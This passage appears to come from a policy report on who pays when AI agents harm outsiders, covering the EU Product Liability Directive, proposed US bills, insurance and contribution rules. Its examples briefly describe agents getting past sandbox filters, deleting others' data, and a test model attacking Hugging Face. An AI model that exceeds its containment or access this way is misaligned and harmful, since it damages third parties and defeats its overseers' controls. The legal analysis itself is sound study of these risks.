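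Software, including AI systems and cloud software, counts as a product. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. The volunteers behind a free sandboxing tool would therefore not be liable for a flaw in it, but a company that built the tool into a commercial agent might be.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. A sandbox fits that description, so the supplier in the example would struggle to defend a filter that let the agent reach an unlisted address.

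The directive covers makers of both components and finished products. If a developer ships an agent that includes another company's sandbox, and a defect in the sandbox makes the product defective, an injured person can claim against both companies. Each is liable for the full amount and can then seek a contribution from the other. Neither can use a contract term, such as a 12-month cap, to limit what it owes the injured person.

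A developer is better protected from liability if the customer buys the sandbox separately. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer doesn't take responsibility for a component merely by making it technically possible to connect it or by recommending a brand. A developer can therefore publish an interface for outside sandboxes without automatically becoming liable for them.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for some defects that appear after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if it still controlled the product and the defect came from its software update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control. A developer that moved its agent to the cloud and left a known flaw in the older local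 version would risk liability.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an agent, this evidence would include logs of its tool calls and network connections. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. A claimant who still faces excessive technical difficulty may need to show only that a defect or its role in the damage was likely.

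But the courier could not use any of this. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless the person uses it only for work; the defective product itself is also excluded |
| A person's private files, destroyed or corrupted | Yes |
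| A company's records | No |
| Lost business with no injury or damage to the claimant's property or private files | No |
| A customer list that leaks but stays intact | No, though EU privacy law may give the people on it a separate claim |

If the agent had instead destroyed the family photographs of 2,000 people, at a loss of $500 each, the total would again be $1 million, and they could claim all of it from either manufacturer. They could not normally use the directive against the shop, because it made neither product. The shop would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified one of the products. Otherwise, the owners of the photographs would have to sue the shop under national negligence law.

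The directive also offers little protection against harm from a laboratory's own tests, because a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. The developer of the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack could probably have used that defence. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it.

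Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product rules into national law. A claimant must first check whether their country has done so, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't ignore clear wording to the contrary.

National laws may also differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence wouldn't cover every previously unknown flaw in a sandbox, because a competent tester could have found many of them with existing methods.

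### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Its wording may change.

If Congress passed such a rule, the courier could pursue the developer without first working out which of the three companies had been careless. Depending on the final wording, the rule might also protect victims of a laboratory's own tests, such as Hugging Face. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether a developer that had paid the courier could recover part of the money from the sandbox supplier and the shop.

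Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills on advanced AI, including the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. AB 316 would therefore probably stay in force.

### Insurance

The shop's ordinary business insurance may not pay, because standard American liability policies often exclude damage to electronic data. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Not every insurer uses them, so the shop would have to read its own policy.

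A cyber policy or a specialist AI policy is more likely to cover the accident. Suppose the shop has $1 million of cover and pays the first $50,000 itself. The insurer pays the other $950,000 and can then pursue the developer and the sandbox supplier in the shop's place. But the caps in the shop's contracts also apply to the insurer, so it could recover at most $72,000.

An insurer in that position has a strong reason to ask about containment before it sells the policy. It could charge less if the sandbox is always on and programmers can't loosen it, and it could refuse to cover an agent that holds other companies' administrator keys. It also has to consider how many of its customers use the same sandbox, because one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once.

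### How liability affects who builds

A developer that must pay for any harm its agent does to outsiders will want control over the containment. It might reasonably refuse to let its agent run in a sandbox it has never tested. Liability would give it a strong reason to improve its own sandbox and default settings, but also a respectable excuse for shutting out independent suppliers.

A contribution rule could reduce that problem. Under such a rule, the courier could collect the full $1 million from the developer, which could then recover $300,000 from the sandbox supplier and $400,000 from the shop. The courier would be paid promptly, and the developer would have less reason to insist on its own sandbox. The current contracts would largely defeat the rule, however, because the developer has agreed to cap what it can recover from the shop and may have no contract with the sandbox supplier.

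Dividing the loss by fault gives each company a reason to keep good records. In the courier's case, the developer's log would show that the agent requested the deletion, the supplier's log that the filter allowed an unlisted address, and the shop's records who had left the key in the folder. Without the supplier's log, the court might not know whether the filter had failed or the shop had approved the address. A court would face a similar problem with Irregular's open connection, whose cause is still unclear.

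A clear interface between the harness and the sandbox makes their records easier to compare. If the harness numbers each tool call and the sandbox records the same number beside the resulting connection, an investigator can follow one action through both products. A supplier that expects its customer to pay for every containment failure has less reason to build such an interface.

Companies can also use outsourcing to shift blame without making an accident less likely. Suppose a developer hires a small evaluator to test a dangerous model, the model causes a $1 million loss, and a court finds the evaluator 80% at fault. If the evaluator has only $100,000 and no insurance, it can't pay most of its $800,000 share.

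| Rule | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | The injured outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Either company can owe the whole loss | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the first rule, the developer can reduce its own liability by giving risky work to a company that can't pay for accidents. Under the second, it has a reason to check the evaluator's containment and finances. It could ask for proof of insurance before handing over a model, as building owners commonly do before a contractor starts work.
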